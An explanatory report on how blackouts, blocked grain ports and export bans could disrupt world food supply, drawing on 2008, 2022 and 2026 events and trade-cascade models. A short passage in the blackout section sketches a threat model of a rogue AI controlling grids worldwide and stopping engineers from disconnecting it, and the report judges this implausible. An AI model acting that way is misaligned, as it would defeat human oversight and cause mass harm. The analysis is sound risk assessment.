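The trade model doesn't account for a shortage of fuel for the ships that carry grain. Moersdorf and colleagues instead assumed that long-distance trade would mostly stop for lack of transport. *Non-food needs if industry is disabled* proposes fitting ships with sails and moving people to the food, and concludes that this could meet nearly everyone's needs, but nobody has tried it on anything like the necessary scale. If trade stopped, the fifth of the world's calories that now crosses a border would stay in the country that grew it, and Djibouti would have almost no cereals.

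### How long recent blackouts lasted

These harvest and trade losses would occur only if the power stayed off for many months, far longer than the large blackouts of 2025 and 2026 lasted.

On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity in about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation. The blackout affected about 60 million people, and heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* reports that European grid operators regard it as the continent's most significant power failure in two decades. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of those operators, found that many interacting factors caused the blackout, including gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected in quick succession. It did not list AI or an attack among the causes.

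Engineers had to restart parts of the system without outside power, a process called a black start. Some early attempts failed and some lines tripped repeatedly. Yet according to Power Peak Digest, eight separate areas of Spain were running again by mid-afternoon, Portugal's transmission system was back shortly after midnight, and Spain's was back by 4 a.m. Restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

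Spain had help from a live grid across the French border. Cuba is a harsher test because it is an island with old power stations and little fuel. By mid-September 2026, it had suffered eight nationwide blackouts that year according to *Cuba's Power Grid Faces Slow Recovery After Eighth Nationwide Blackout in 2026* (Morales, 2026), while *Cuba's power grid collapses again* (CBS News, 2026) counted at least six. In July, engineers reconnected the country in two days (Torres, 2026, *Cuban National Power Grid Restored After Countrywide Blackout*). In August, the grid failed on a Sunday night and collapsed again on Monday while crews were restoring it (The Straits Times, 2026, *Cuba's power grid collapses again during restoration efforts after nationwide blackout*). It was running by late Tuesday morning (Castillo, 2026, *The Cuban Electric Company Announces Restoration of National Power Grid*).

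A reconnected grid can still be short of power. Cuba has received only one major shipment of Russian crude since the United States tightened its oil restrictions in January, according to Xinhua's *Cuba suffers another nationwide blackout* (2026). The Rio Times' *Cuba Grid Fails Again in 2 Eastern Provinces* (2026) reported that in late October the country was more than 1,700 megawatts short and a failed line cut off two eastern provinces.

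The Iberian and Cuban cases suggest that engineers can restart an intact grid in hours or days, even without help from a neighbor. Keeping it running is harder if fuel and parts are scarce, as they would be after a worldwide failure. Neither case shows how long recovery would take if a large share of the equipment were damaged. Large transformers are often custom-built and take 12 to 24 months to produce, according to Moersdorf and colleagues, and the factories that make them need electricity.

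### Could an AI-driven failure do this?

Researchers who study this scenario have a reasonable case for taking it seriously. Grids increasingly rely on networked computers, so the same attack or faulty software could reach many of them. If enough equipment were damaged, countries would compete for the same replacements while their factories stood idle. Preparation would also cost little compared with the possible harm. Denkenberger and colleagues estimated that backup radios, instructions and plans would cost about $30 million to $50 million.

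Denkenberger and colleagues also estimated the risk of a near-total loss of global industry. The version of their calculation that relies largely on Denkenberger's judgment puts it at 0.3 percent per year, and Sandberg's version puts it at 0.09 percent, or about 26 percent and 9 percent over a century. These figures are informed guesses that cover every cause, including nuclear war, extreme solar storms and pandemics. They knew of no quantitative estimate for a global cyberattack, so the figures are of almost no use for judging the risk from AI. Denkenberger, who works for ALLFED, also co-wrote the studies of harvests, trade and the American food supply described above, so the case depends heavily on one group of researchers.

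The best argument against a single worldwide failure is that the world has no single grid. *Characterizing the Role of Power Grids in Internet Resilience* (2023) maps 43 large grids, each synchronized separately. The Iberian collapse spread in seconds because generators on the same grid affect one another, but a disturbance of that kind cannot travel from Spain to Japan, which is on a separate grid. To cause a worldwide outage, something would have to disable dozens of grids separately and then stop engineers from restarting them.

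Experts disagree about whether even solar storms, which could reach many grids at once, would cause long outages. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* cites studies that cast doubt on this, including one by North America's grid reliability body. ALLFED itself considers solar storms unlikely to directly cause a global loss of electricity. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a severe AI-caused disruption need not become global, because redundancy and fallbacks can contain it.

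Separate grids offer less protection if they share software, since a bad update can reach Spain and Japan on the same day. *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* (heise online) reports that the official investigation found that a lack of automation had contributed to the blackout, so operators may also automate more. But an accidental software fault would normally leave the equipment intact, so operators could remove the software and restart the grid, as they do after other blackouts. A lasting loss of electricity would require an error that also caused widespread physical damage.

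People misusing AI could do more harm than an accident, because they could choose their targets and strike again during repairs. A regional outage is still much more plausible than a global one. Denkenberger puts the yearly chance of losing a tenth of the world's industry at 3 percent and Sandberg puts it at 0.4 percent, each several times his figure for a near-total loss. A regional outage could affect food elsewhere if it hit the United States or Central Europe, which grow much of the grain that other countries buy. But unaffected countries could send transformers, fuel and food.

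An AI system acting against human interests could keep the power off worldwide only if it controlled grids in many countries and could stop engineers from disconnecting it and running the grids by hand. No known incident has come close to meeting both conditions.

Governments might also turn the power off themselves. Denkenberger and colleagues mention deliberately cutting electricity as a way to stop a rogue AI, much like the emergency shutdown that Gruetzemacher describes. This is the easiest cause of a worldwide outage to imagine, because governments already control the switches and would not have to break anything. It would also be the easiest to reverse. Jehn told Advanced Science News (*Just how secure is the global food supply?*, 2024) that if power returned within a few months, "many of our worst predictions won't happen", because factories could start making fertilizer and fuel again.

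A two-month shutdown, plus the weeks that fertilizer plants need to restart, would cut a year's nitrogen supply by a quarter to a third and the harvest on the example wheat field by no more than about 8 percent. The shutdown itself would be far more dangerous than the lost fertilizer, because cities would have to find water and food with hardly any working pumps, refrigerators or trucks, unless governments kept power on for water and food supplies.

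## Grain ports and sea routes, from the Black Sea to the canals

When a port or strait closes, the grain still exists, but the people who need it may not be able to get it. How badly they suffer depends on whether ships can take another route and whether importers can buy elsewhere. War has closed most of Ukraine's grain ports twice, in 2022 and 2026, so there is good evidence on what happens when one large exporter drops out of the market. There is much less evidence on what would happen if many exporters' ports failed at the same time.

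### The Chatham House map

In 2017 Chatham House identified 14 chokepoints in world food trade: eight straits and canals, three groups of ports, and three inland networks of roads, railways and rivers that carry crops to those ports. The researchers chose the straits and canals using studies of transport networks, ship-tracking data and advice from the shipping industry. They took figures for trade between each pair of countries from the resourcetrade.earth database and assumed which route the bulk ships carrying it would take. The results, given here for 2015, are therefore estimates, not counts of passing ships.

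| Chokepoint | Share of world exports that use it | If it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Strait of Malacca | Over a quarter of soybeans, a fifth of rice | Short detour at little extra cost |
| Panama Canal | A fifth of soybeans, a sixth of maize | Much longer and more expensive voyage |
| Turkish Straits | A fifth of wheat, a sixth of maize | No other sea route |
| US Gulf Coast ports | A fifth of maize, 17% of soybeans | Only what other ports and railways can absorb |
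| Southern Brazilian ports | Nearly a quarter of soybeans | Only what other ports can absorb |
| Black Sea ports | 26% of wheat | Only what other ports and railways can absorb |

Ships can avoid the Dover Strait as easily as the Strait of Malacca. The Suez Canal, the Strait of Gibraltar and the Bab al-Mandab, at the southern end of the Red Sea, are about as hard to avoid as the Panama Canal. There is no alternative sea route to the Strait of Hormuz.

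A country can depend heavily on straits and canals without being in much danger if ships have other routes. About 87 percent of China's grain and fertilizer imports passed through at least one of the eight straits and canals, but only 4 percent passed through one that ships could not avoid. In the Middle East and North Africa, over a third of grain imports passed through one with no alternative route. Worldwide, 55 percent of exports of the four main crops passed through one of the eight, and 11 percent had to use the Turkish Straits or Hormuz.

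Russia and Ukraine now account for about 32 percent of the world's wheat trade, according to IFPRI's *Tensions in the Black Sea and regional droughts spark rising global wheat*, and most of their wheat crosses the Black Sea. In 2017, Chatham House expected the Panama and Suez canals to cope relatively well with growing traffic, but drought and attacks on ships have since disrupted both routes. The Turkish Straits stayed open during both Black Sea blockades because the fighting stopped the grain before it reached them.

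Hormuz has also proved a less complete barrier to grain than it looks on a map. After the strait closed in 2026, Saudi Arabia began landing grain on its Red Sea coast instead, according to Kpler (2026). Iran could not do the same on a large scale because its livestock industry is clustered near the Gulf. Even when a strait has no sea detour, a country may still be able to bring grain in by land if it has a second coast and enough trucks.

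### What a detour costs

A grounded ship closed the Suez Canal for six days in 2021, which affected 15 percent of the world's container capacity, according to AgManager.info. In 2023 and 2024 a drought cut daily passages through the Panama Canal by more than a third, and many grain ships took longer routes. From late 2023 the Houthi movement in Yemen attacked ships in the Red Sea, and many owners sent their vessels around Africa. IFPRI reports that the attacks resumed in 2026.

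Sailing around Africa instead of through the Suez Canal adds roughly 6,500 nautical miles, or about 20 days, to a wheat shipment from the Black Sea to East Asia. If the ship carries 60,000 tonnes and costs $35,000 a day in hire and fuel, the detour adds about $12 a tonne, less any canal toll saved. That $12 is around 4 percent of the price of a tonne of wheat delivered to Egypt in August 2026.

The bigger problem is the loss of shipping capacity. A round trip that used to take 65 days now takes about 105, so the same ships carry nearly 40 percent less grain in a year. Freight rates rise if many routes lengthen at once, and importers wait three weeks longer for the first delayed cargo. A country with a month of wheat in its silos can cover that delay, but one that already imports food for hungry people on a fixed aid budget will buy less if freight rates rise.

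### Ukraine's blocked ports in 2022

Before Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine exported 5 to 6 million tonnes of grain in a typical month of the season, mostly by sea. In March it exported only a few hundred thousand tonnes, and around 20 million tonnes sat in storage. FAO's food price index, which averages 100 for 2014 to 2016, reached a record 159.3 that month, according to *Ukraine's Grain Export Routes* (Good, 2026).

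In May the European Union opened overland routes through Poland, Romania and Moldova, using railways, roads and the Danube. They were slow and expensive, partly because Ukraine's railway tracks are wider than those of most of its western neighbors, so workers had to move the grain into other wagons or change the wheels. IFPRI notes that the extra grain also lowered prices for farmers in neighboring countries and raised their transport costs. The routes carried a useful part of the harvest, but Ukraine could not replace its seaports in a few months.

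In July 2022 the UN and Turkey brokered an agreement that let ships load at three Ukrainian ports. The first ship left on 1 August, just over five months after the invasion. By the UN's count, ships carried nearly 33 million tonnes of food under the agreement in a year, about half Ukraine's pre-war rate. Russia withdrew from the agreement on 17 July 2023. Ukraine then opened a corridor along the western coast, through Romanian and Bulgarian waters, and by early 2024 it was exporting nearly as much as before the war.

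IFPRI credits the fall in prices to the agreement and to exemptions for food and fertilizer in the sanctions against Russia. These can explain only part of the fall, because wheat futures were back to about their pre-invasion level by mid-July 2022, before any ship had sailed under the agreement. Traders may have expected a deal, but the Northern Hemisphere harvest was also coming in and Russia was still exporting. The world got through the five months between closure and reopening because most other grain ports kept working.

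The people who went short of food were mainly poor households in countries that had relied on Black Sea wheat, such as Lebanon and Somalia. Verschuur and colleagues cite research showing that prices in the most exposed countries could rise about ten times as much as the world price. Nobody has a reliable count of the people who went hungry from the blockade alone, because the pandemic, drought and expensive energy were hurting the same households.

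China, Spain and Turkey received the most grain under the Black Sea Grain Initiative, and low-income countries directly received only a few percent. The agreement could still help poor importers by lowering prices, even without direct shipments, although critics took their small share to mean that it did little for the hungry. A Spanish pig farmer who can buy Ukrainian maize, for example, does not bid for grain from elsewhere. The World Food Programme also shipped more than 700,000 tonnes of Ukrainian wheat to countries including Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen.

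### The larger blockade of 2026

The 2026 blockade removed more grain from the market because it stopped Russia's exports as well as Ukraine's. Both countries stepped up attacks on each other's ports and ships in the summer. By mid-August they had lost over 97 percent of their grain export capacity in the Black Sea and the Sea of Azov, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Attacks on Shipping Shut Down Black Sea Grain Exports* (2026). In the previous season that capacity had handled 7.2 million tonnes a month, roughly a sixth of the world's cereal trade.

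| Grain exports in September | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, through the Black Sea and Sea of Azov | 4.74 million tonnes | 0.30 million tonnes |
| Ukraine, through all its ports | 2.10 million tonnes | 0.81 million tonnes |
| Both | 6.84 million tonnes | 1.11 million tonnes |

*Black Sea Shipping Attacks Hammer Russian and Ukrainian Grain Exports* (Good, 2026) is the source of these figures. Ukraine could still export by rail and along the Danube, as it had learned to do in 2022, and its agriculture minister expected the country to reach about half of its export potential without the main seaports. Russia has Baltic ports, but IFPRI notes that they are far from the grain-growing regions and cannot load nearly as much.

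Wheat prices rose much less than one would expect from the loss of exports. In August they were about 30 percent higher than a year earlier. FAO reported that they rose another 6.3 percent in September, which it attributed to the Black Sea and to dry weather in North America. By November wheat prices were mixed, and FAO's food price index stood at 132.0, about 17 percent below its 2022 peak.

Large stocks and good harvests let many importers put off buying. Egypt, Morocco and Turkey all harvested enough wheat to reduce their imports, according to *联合国粮农组织：11月全球食品价格指数环比下降1.3%* (李, 2026), a Chinese report on FAO's forecasts. FAO expects world cereal trade to shrink by 4 percent in the 2026/27 season. The same blockade after a poor harvest would probably have raised prices far more.

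*Egypt wheat price hits record high as Black Sea routes falter* (Saher, 2026) reports that wheat delivered to Egypt cost $301 a tonne on 26 August, 5.6 percent more than six days earlier. Egypt paid well over $400 in the spring of 2022, so the record probably belongs to a newer price series. Private importers had about a month's stock left, and up to 70 ships were waiting to use the Danube route. *Egypt shifts wheat purchases away from Russia and Ukraine* (Katola, 2026) describes how Egypt had adapted by September by buying from other suppliers. Many smaller importers lack the money and port capacity that allowed Egypt to switch.

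The time to repair is already over four months. Turkey and the UN have pressed for a truce, but Vladimir Putin rejected a pause in the strikes (Axe, 2026, *Black Sea grain war escalates*). Even a truce would not restore all the capacity at once. Official Ukrainian counts put damaged port facilities at 651 from 2022 to 2025 and 1,090 by mid-August 2026 (cited in Epureanu and Mereminskaya, 2026, *Reaping what they sow*). Ships also need crews willing to sail, and attacks in the Black Sea have killed at least 40 sailors this year.

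A long blockade eventually reduces the harvest too, because farmers who cannot sell their grain plant less. Ukraine's agriculture minister told Reuters in November that the 2027 harvest could fall from 62 million tonnes to 30 million if the ports stayed closed (Good, 2026, *Black Sea Port Blockages Threaten Ukraine’s Next Grain Crop*). He expected maize to suffer most, since farmers had already sown the wheat. His estimate may be pessimistic, because he was also asking for €1.1 billion in aid to reduce export costs, but reduced planting would still leave less grain to export if the ports reopened next autumn.

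### A model of 177 countries

The food-shock model by Verschuur and colleagues, mentioned at the start, estimates how far trade can make up for losses like these. It covers wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, and treats each crop separately. It works in four steps:

1. The model starts from each country's average production, consumption and trade in 2017 to 2021.
2. A separate crop model, run with 54 years of past weather, gives 54 possible harvests for each country. Governments and traders can add grain from their stocks, but farmers cannot grow more that year.
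3. Buyers choose the cheapest grain after paying for storage, transport, port fees and tariffs. If prices rise, they consume less.
4. The model searches for a set of prices and shipments at which no buyer could save money by switching suppliers.

For any two countries that trade with each other, the result has to satisfy a simple rule:

price in the importing country = price in the exporting country + cost of moving the grain

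If a war doubles the cost of moving grain from Ukraine, the left side rises until another supplier becomes cheaper, and the buyer switches.

Verschuur and colleagues then applied three shocks based on the events of 2022 and 2023, separately and together. In the Ukraine shock, Ukraine has 40 percent less grain to supply, its shipments outside Europe cost twice as much, and trade with Russia costs 50 percent more. In the input-price shock, fertilizer prices triple and diesel and pesticide prices double. The third shock is the trade bans governments imposed in those years. The table gives the median effect of all three together across the 54 weather years.

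| Crop | Rise in consumer price | Fall in consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 51.5% | 8.9% |
| Rice | 47.8% | 4.5% |
| Maize | 40.1% | 4.1% |
| Soybeans | 22.6% | 4.4% |

These are world averages, and poor households would cut back more than rich ones. Part of the fall would come from feeding less grain to animals.

For most crops, the difference between a bad-weather year and a typical one is often larger than the extra harm from the war, the input prices or the bans. In the worst weather, the combined shock costs consumers over $600 billion, measured by the gap between what people would be willing to pay for food and what they pay. That total seems to be the sum of each crop's losses in its worst year, and those years may not coincide.

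Verschuur and colleagues found that the input-price shock did more harm than the loss of Ukrainian supply in most regions. They explain that farmers in every country need fuel and fertilizer, whereas importers can replace Ukrainian wheat. This is plausible, but the model's assumptions also favor the result. The model passes the whole increase in farmers' costs on to consumers within the year, even though the harvest is already fixed and farmers have to sell their wheat at the market price, whatever next year's fertilizer costs. The Hormuz closure hardly moved grain prices at first, because expensive inputs mainly affect later harvests, which a one-year model leaves out. So the result is weak evidence that a fertilizer shock would hurt people more in the first year than port closures would.

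### What if importers cannot switch?

Losing Ukrainian grain has a small effect in the model because importers can always turn to other suppliers if they pay more. Jehn and colleagues, whose trade model is described in the previous section, instead assume that importers find no new suppliers.

Suppose a country gets half its wheat from ports that close, and the higher prices other suppliers charge raise the country's wheat price by 15 percent. The ratio of price to consumption in the wheat results above gives a rough idea of how the country's buyers would respond.

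| How much of the lost wheat the country can replace | Fall in consumption | Price of wheat |
|---|---|---|
| As much as people will buy at the higher price | 3% | 15% higher |
| Half | 25% | More than three times as high |
| None | 50% | Beyond what most people could pay |

The last two rows apply the ratio far outside the conditions it came from, so only the direction is reliable. The closure raises prices moderately if trade is flexible, but it is a disaster for a country with neither flexible trade nor stocks.

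The events of 2022 and 2026 support the version in which trade adjusts flexibly, for importers with money. Verschuur and colleagues acknowledge that economists disagree about how quickly trade can shift after a shock, and that low-income countries tend to lose more, perhaps because they have less bargaining power. In their results, wheat consumers suffered most in countries with small stocks and few suppliers, such as Zambia, Madagascar and Mongolia. But countries that grew nearly all their own maize, such as Uganda, had more trouble replacing it than countries that imported more.

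An AI-driven disruption could remove this flexibility if terminals in many countries relied on the same faulty system. The closest published estimate comes from Chatham House, which imagined a hurricane on the US Gulf Coast, impassable roads in Brazil and a Black Sea heatwave at the same time. Together they could halt or delay about 51 percent of world soybean exports, 41 percent of maize and 18 percent of wheat. The calculation adds up each region's usual exports and does not cover how long the delay would last or how many people would go hungry.

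The length of a stoppage would matter more than the number of ports. If every grain port in the world worked at 70 percent of its normal rate for a month, importers would receive 30 percent less than usual, and a month's stock would cover that gap for over three months. Ports that could then run at 110 percent would clear the backlog in about three months. If the ports stopped completely, ships already at sea would keep arriving for one to five weeks, depending on the route. An importer near its suppliers with a month's stock would start to run out after five or six weeks. A software error would be easier to fix than the Black Sea blockade because ships would not be under attack during the repairs.

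Researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research are building a model that could test such cases. *Food security impacts of chokepoint disruptions in global crop supply chains* (Kinkel, Kuhla and Otto, 2026) describes a map of the world's roads, railways, waterways and shipping lanes that includes costs and waiting times at ports and borders. The model finds the cheapest route between every pair of provinces, estimates how much of each crop they trade, and sends the crops along those routes. The researchers can then switch off one or more chokepoints and recalculate. They plan to report how many people each failure affects and how much the detours add to transport costs.

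The Potsdam model is still in development, and the researchers had not published results when they described it at a conference in May 2026. To represent a shared AI failure, it would need a list of which ports use the same software. It would also need limits on how much extra grain each working port can load, or it would route the world's wheat through the few ports still open.

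## Export bans and the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008

The price of rice tripled in the six months to April 2008, although ports were open and harvests were good. Governments created most of the scarcity, some by restricting exports and others by panic buying. AI systems already advise grain traders and could later advise ministries, so it matters how such decisions spread between countries.

### Harvests and stocks before the crisis

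From 2000 to 2007, countries exported only 7 percent of their rice, compared with 20 percent of their wheat, according to David Dawe and Tom Slayton's chapter in *Safeguarding food security in volatile global markets* (Prakash, 2011). A government that holds back a small part of its harvest can therefore remove a large part of the rice available to importers.

Neither harvests nor stocks justified the export bans. Farmers grew 642 million tonnes of paddy in 2006/07, 1.1 percent more than the year before, and the next two harvests were even bigger. World stocks had held steady at 18 percent of a year's use for three years. That was half the level of 2000/01, but almost all of the decline was in China, which had run down enormous reserves without changing its trade much.

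India's ban on rice exports followed from a poor wheat harvest. Bad weather damaged the 2006 crop, and the country imported 6.7 million tonnes of wheat, its most in over 30 years. World wheat prices then rose 67 percent between May and September 2007. With elections approaching, the government did not want to buy more wheat at those prices. On 9 October it banned exports of all rice except basmati, a more expensive kind, so that people in India could eat rice instead.

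### Seven months of bans and panic buying

The table combines two price series. The Thai price is for a high grade at the port of export, and the Philippine price is for a lower grade from Vietnam, including delivery.

| Date | Decision | Price per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | India bans exports, then sets a minimum export price instead | $335 (Thai) |
| December | The Philippines buys from Vietnam | $410 (Philippine) |
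| January 2008 | The Philippines buys again | $481 (Philippine) |
| February | Vietnam bans new export sales | $481 (Thai) |
| March | The Philippines buys again | $716 (Philippine) |
| April | India returns to a full ban, and the Philippines buys again | $1,200 (Philippine) |
| May | The Philippines cancels a purchase, and the United States lets Japan re-export rice | Over $1,000 (Thai) |
| June | Vietnam lifts its ban | About $935 (Philippine) |

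Vietnam's government restricted exports because cold weather was damaging crops in the north, though the main harvest in the south turned out to be a record. Egypt and Cambodia also restricted exports. Malaysia announced plans to increase its rice reserve sixfold.

The Philippines, then the world's largest rice importer, did the most to drive up the price. According to *Rice Crisis Forensics* (Slayton 2009), its state importer was down to eight days' supply by early February, largely because Vietnam was late delivering rice it had already sold. But private traders had plenty of rice, and Filipino farmers were about to harvest a record dry-season crop. The government still paid $150 a tonne above the market price in March. Nine days before its April purchase, it announced another large one for May, which gave sellers a reason to wait.

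Fear then spread to traders and millers. Filipino police raided warehouses to find hoarders, who faced life in prison. Newspapers reported that many mills shut because their owners feared they could be arrested for holding even normal stocks. In Ho Chi Minh City, people who usually traded other goods heard what the Philippines had paid for rice and started buying it, and local prices doubled within two days.

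India exported about 3.2 million tonnes less ordinary rice in 2008 than in 2007. That was roughly a tenth of world rice trade and under 1 percent of world production. Thailand, which never restricted exports, shipped 3.1 million tonnes more than usual in the year to September 2008. The periods don't match exactly, but Thai exporters seem to have replaced almost all the rice that India withheld. The price tripled anyway, because importers could not know that Thailand would keep selling. Thai ministers added to the uncertainty by talking about export limits and proposing a cartel.

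### The Japanese rice that never left

Japan had more than 1.5 million tonnes of imported rice in its warehouses, much of it American. Japan did not want the rice but had to buy it under world trade rules, and it could not re-export any without American permission. KBIA (2011) describes how Slayton and the economist Peter Timmer campaigned for the United States to give that permission.

On 14 May 2008 a news agency quoted an American official as saying that Washington would not object to Japan exporting rice. American rice futures fell for four straight days, and Thai futures had lost 29 percent by 3 June. Japan then pledged to export over 300,000 tonnes but never fulfilled the pledge. Its total rice exports that year were 117,000 tonnes, less than in 2007.

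So the promise of Japanese rice helped end the crisis, although Slayton, who had campaigned for the deal, is not a neutral judge of how much it helped. The Philippines had withdrawn from the market nine days earlier, and Pakistan announced that it had another million tonnes to sell. Vietnam's return in June and the financial crisis pushed prices down further, and by mid-December Thai rice cost $515. A promise could calm buyers because the rice they feared losing still existed, but after a harvest failure someone would have had to ship the promised rice.

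### How much of the price rise came from trade policy

When the world price rises, a government can shield its own consumers by taxing or banning exports, or by cutting its import tariffs. If many governments do this, people consume as much as before and the world price has to rise further to balance supply and demand. In the simplest case, in which all governments respond alike and farmers cannot grow more in time:

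rise in world price = rise without shielding ÷ share of the rise that governments let through

If every government lets half of any increase in the world price reach its domestic market, a shock that would have raised the world price by 10 percent raises it by 20 percent. Domestic prices then rise by half of that, or 10 percent, so shielding achieves nothing on average. Martin and Anderson (2011), in *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms*, compare this to a stadium crowd that stands up for a better view.

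They estimated the effect of trade policy from changes in the gap between domestic and world prices. The world price of rice rose 127 percent between 2005 and 2008. Trade policy alone would have raised it by about 46 percent, and everything else by about 55 percent (1.46 × 1.55 ≈ 2.27). On that basis, policy accounts for 45 percent of the rise in the price of rice and about 30 percent of the rise for wheat.

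The 45 percent includes tariff cuts by importers as well as export bans, and it covers three years, not just the spike. It also leaves out hoarding and the prices the Philippines agreed to pay. Dawe and Slayton studied the spike and concluded that "policies and panic are the only plausible explanation" for why rice rose so much faster than wheat. They don't give a percentage, but the Thai export figures support their account.

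A ban can still make sense to the government that imposes it. Indian shoppers paid 27 percent more for rice in July 2008 than a year earlier, while the world price had more than doubled. In *Food Price Spikes, Price Insulation and Poverty*, Anderson, Ivanic and Martin estimate that governments' combined efforts to shield their consumers from rising prices pushed 8 million more people into poverty in 2008, though this estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The shielding seems mainly to have moved hardship from countries that could protect their consumers to countries that could not.

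### Russia in 2010 and India in 2022 and 2023

Russia had a real shortage when it banned grain exports in August 2010. Drought and fires had cut its wheat harvest by about a third, and the ban lasted until July 2011. Wheat prices nearly doubled between June and early August, mostly before the ban took effect, as traders saw the crop failing. Ukraine set export quotas, but the United States and Australia kept selling, and world wheat stocks were much larger than in 2007. The price stayed below its 2008 peak.

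India supplied about 40 percent of the world's rice exports by 2022. In September of that year it banned exports of broken rice, a cheap grade that people in parts of Africa eat and farmers elsewhere feed to animals, and put a 20 percent duty on some other kinds. In July 2023 it banned exports of ordinary white rice as well. Thai prices rose by about a fifth within weeks, to their highest since 2008, but did not triple as they had then. India kept selling basmati and parboiled rice and made exceptions for some governments, while Thailand and Vietnam kept exporting. India was a much bigger supplier than in 2007 and 2008, so the smaller price rise was mostly due to how other countries reacted.

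Governments could have reversed these bans in minutes but kept them long after the emergencies ended. India was still restricting rice exports in November 2009, after record harvests. Its 2023 ban on white rice exports lasted 14 months. It did not lift its curbs on broken rice exports until March 2025, according to EconoTimes' *PTI Reports IREF Warning Over Possible Indian Broken Rice Export Curbs* (2026).

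India may soon restrict rice exports again. Domestic prices have risen 17 percent (Free Press Journal, *India’s Rice Exporters Dodge Immediate Restrictions*), and the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reports that the government is weighing a duty of up to 30 percent on exports of non-basmati rice and could decide in December. Thai rice cost 29 percent more in September than a year earlier, and the Philippines and Malaysia are stocking up because of El Niño (Xinhua, *Thailand's rice exports fall 19 pct in first 9 months*, 2026). A duty would probably cause less trouble than in 2008, because importers could still buy rice if they paid more, and because S&P Global projects that world stocks will equal 36 percent of a year's use, twice the level before the 2007 ban (ANI, *Global Rice Output to Fall 9M Tonnes in 2026-27*, 2026).

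### A trade cascade in three countries

In a trade cascade, one country's cut in exports leads others to cut theirs. Burkholz and Schweitzer (2019), in *International crop trade networks*, simulate this with two rules:

shortfall = usual consumption − production − imports + exports

new exports = old exports − the shortfall, or zero if the shortfall is larger

When a country runs short, it first cuts its exports by the same percentage for every customer. Any customer that then runs short follows the same rules. The cascade stops when no country with a shortfall has any exports left to cut.

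Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional effects of cross-product substitution on systemic risk*, add two steps before the export cut. A country first draws on its reserves, then replaces some of the missing crop with another. It then cuts exports and tries to import more, and people eat less only if a gap remains.

An invented example shows how the shortage moves. For simplicity, it leaves out the attempt to import more. Countries A, B and C each eat 100 units of grain a year. A grows 130 and exports 20 to B and 10 to C. B grows 90 and exports 10 to C. C grows 80 and exports nothing. Then A loses 25 units of its harvest.

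| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain lost | 25 from the harvest | 10 from A | 5 from A and 6 from B |
| Taken from reserves | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Replaced with another crop | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Exports cut | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| Shortage that remains | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Only C goes short, though its own harvest was normal. If all three had shared the remaining shortage, each would have eaten 2 percent less grain instead of C eating 6 percent less. Without reserves or other crops, B would be short by about 7 units and C by about 18. If B panics and decides to add 4 units to its reserves, it stops exporting altogether and C's shortage grows to 10 units.

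### What the cascade models find

*Assessing the evolving fragility of the global food system* (Puma et al., 2015) found that the number of trade links for wheat and rice doubled between 1992 and 2009. In its simulations of large regional crop failures, the least developed countries lost rice imports equal to an average of 8 percent of their staple food supply under the trade network of the mid-1990s and 14 percent under that of the late 2000s, because they had come to depend more on imports. More links can also help, since a country with many suppliers can replace one it loses. *The Global Food Trade Network as a Complex Adaptive System* (Li, Wu and Tu, 2026) reviews research on both effects and describes the wheat network as robust and the rice network as brittle.

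Burkholz and Schweitzer simulated cuts to one country's supply at a time, either by a quarter or by a fixed amount based on the average country's harvest, and followed the cascade through 176 countries. Rice was especially prone to cascades, and many Asian and African countries were among the most exposed. Some of the damage appeared far from its origin, as when a failure of South Africa's maize crop caused the largest shortages in Japan and South America.

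Guo and colleagues found that switching crops helps if the other crop is plentiful. When rice ran short and people ate wheat instead, the average shortage across countries shrank. But replacing wheat with rice could make the total shortage worse, because the rice market was too small. This happened when 50 to 80 percent of a country's wheat harvest failed and countries tried to replace at least half of their missing wheat with rice. India's decision in 2007 was also a switch from wheat to rice, though in response to a much smaller loss.

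Guo and colleagues also simulated India's 2023 ban on some rice exports. Eating more wheat reduced the average country's shortage by 23 percent, and more than two thirds of countries benefited. The United Arab Emirates did well because it had wheat reserves and several suppliers, while the Maldives, which had neither, ended up worse off. Laos grows most of its own rice but imports wheat, and went short only because other countries were buying more wheat. These patterns are more useful than the percentages, because the simulation removed India's entire rice harvest to represent a partial export ban, and the average gives the Maldives the same weight as China.

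The models of Guo and colleagues and of Burkholz and Schweitzer omit prices, so their simulated countries lose grain in proportion to past trade. In reality, richer buyers would outbid poorer ones. Burkholz and Schweitzer also omit reserves, which makes their cascades too severe. Both models start with a physical loss of food, so they would have simulated no disruption from India in October 2007, when it had no shortage of rice.

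### How AI advice could change a cascade

No trade cascade is known to have started with AI advice, so the likely effects of such advice have to be inferred from 2008 and from experiments. Suppose that in the three-country example A's harvest is normal, but an AI system misreads crop or warehouse records and reports to the ministry that 25 units are missing. A makes the same cuts, and people in C eat 6 percent less while the 25 units sit in A's silos. Officials in 2008 would have struggled to catch such an error because figures on rice stocks were unreliable, as Dawe and Slayton acknowledge. A false report of another country's ban could also set off panic. In April 2008, news reports that Brazil had banned all rice exports alarmed buyers, although the ban covered only government stocks.

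Shared forecasts could send too many buyers to the same place. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine AI agents each had to choose between two services with limited capacity. Researchers told all nine that one service had just completed a job. When every agent chose that service, the other stood idle, and the group completed fewer jobs than if the agents had chosen at random in the best proportions. Importers could make a similar mistake if their systems all recommended Thai rice on the same morning while Pakistan also had rice to sell. In a real market, though, the Thai price would rise, and some of them would buy from Pakistan instead.

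AI would mainly speed up traders' reactions, because a ban still needs a minister's signature. In 2008, four months passed between India's first ban and Vietnam's, long enough for diplomats to have reassured importers. AI could shorten that gap by advising every ministry within an hour of the first announcement, though it could also spread good news faster.

AI could slow a cascade of export bans and panic buying by giving governments better estimates of stocks and harvests, or by showing ministers how a ban would raise their own country's prices for other foods. In 2008 this might have helped the Philippines, whose officials expected a record crop but bought rice as if the harvest would fail. It would probably have helped less in India, where the government knew it had plenty of rice and kept its export restrictions anyway.

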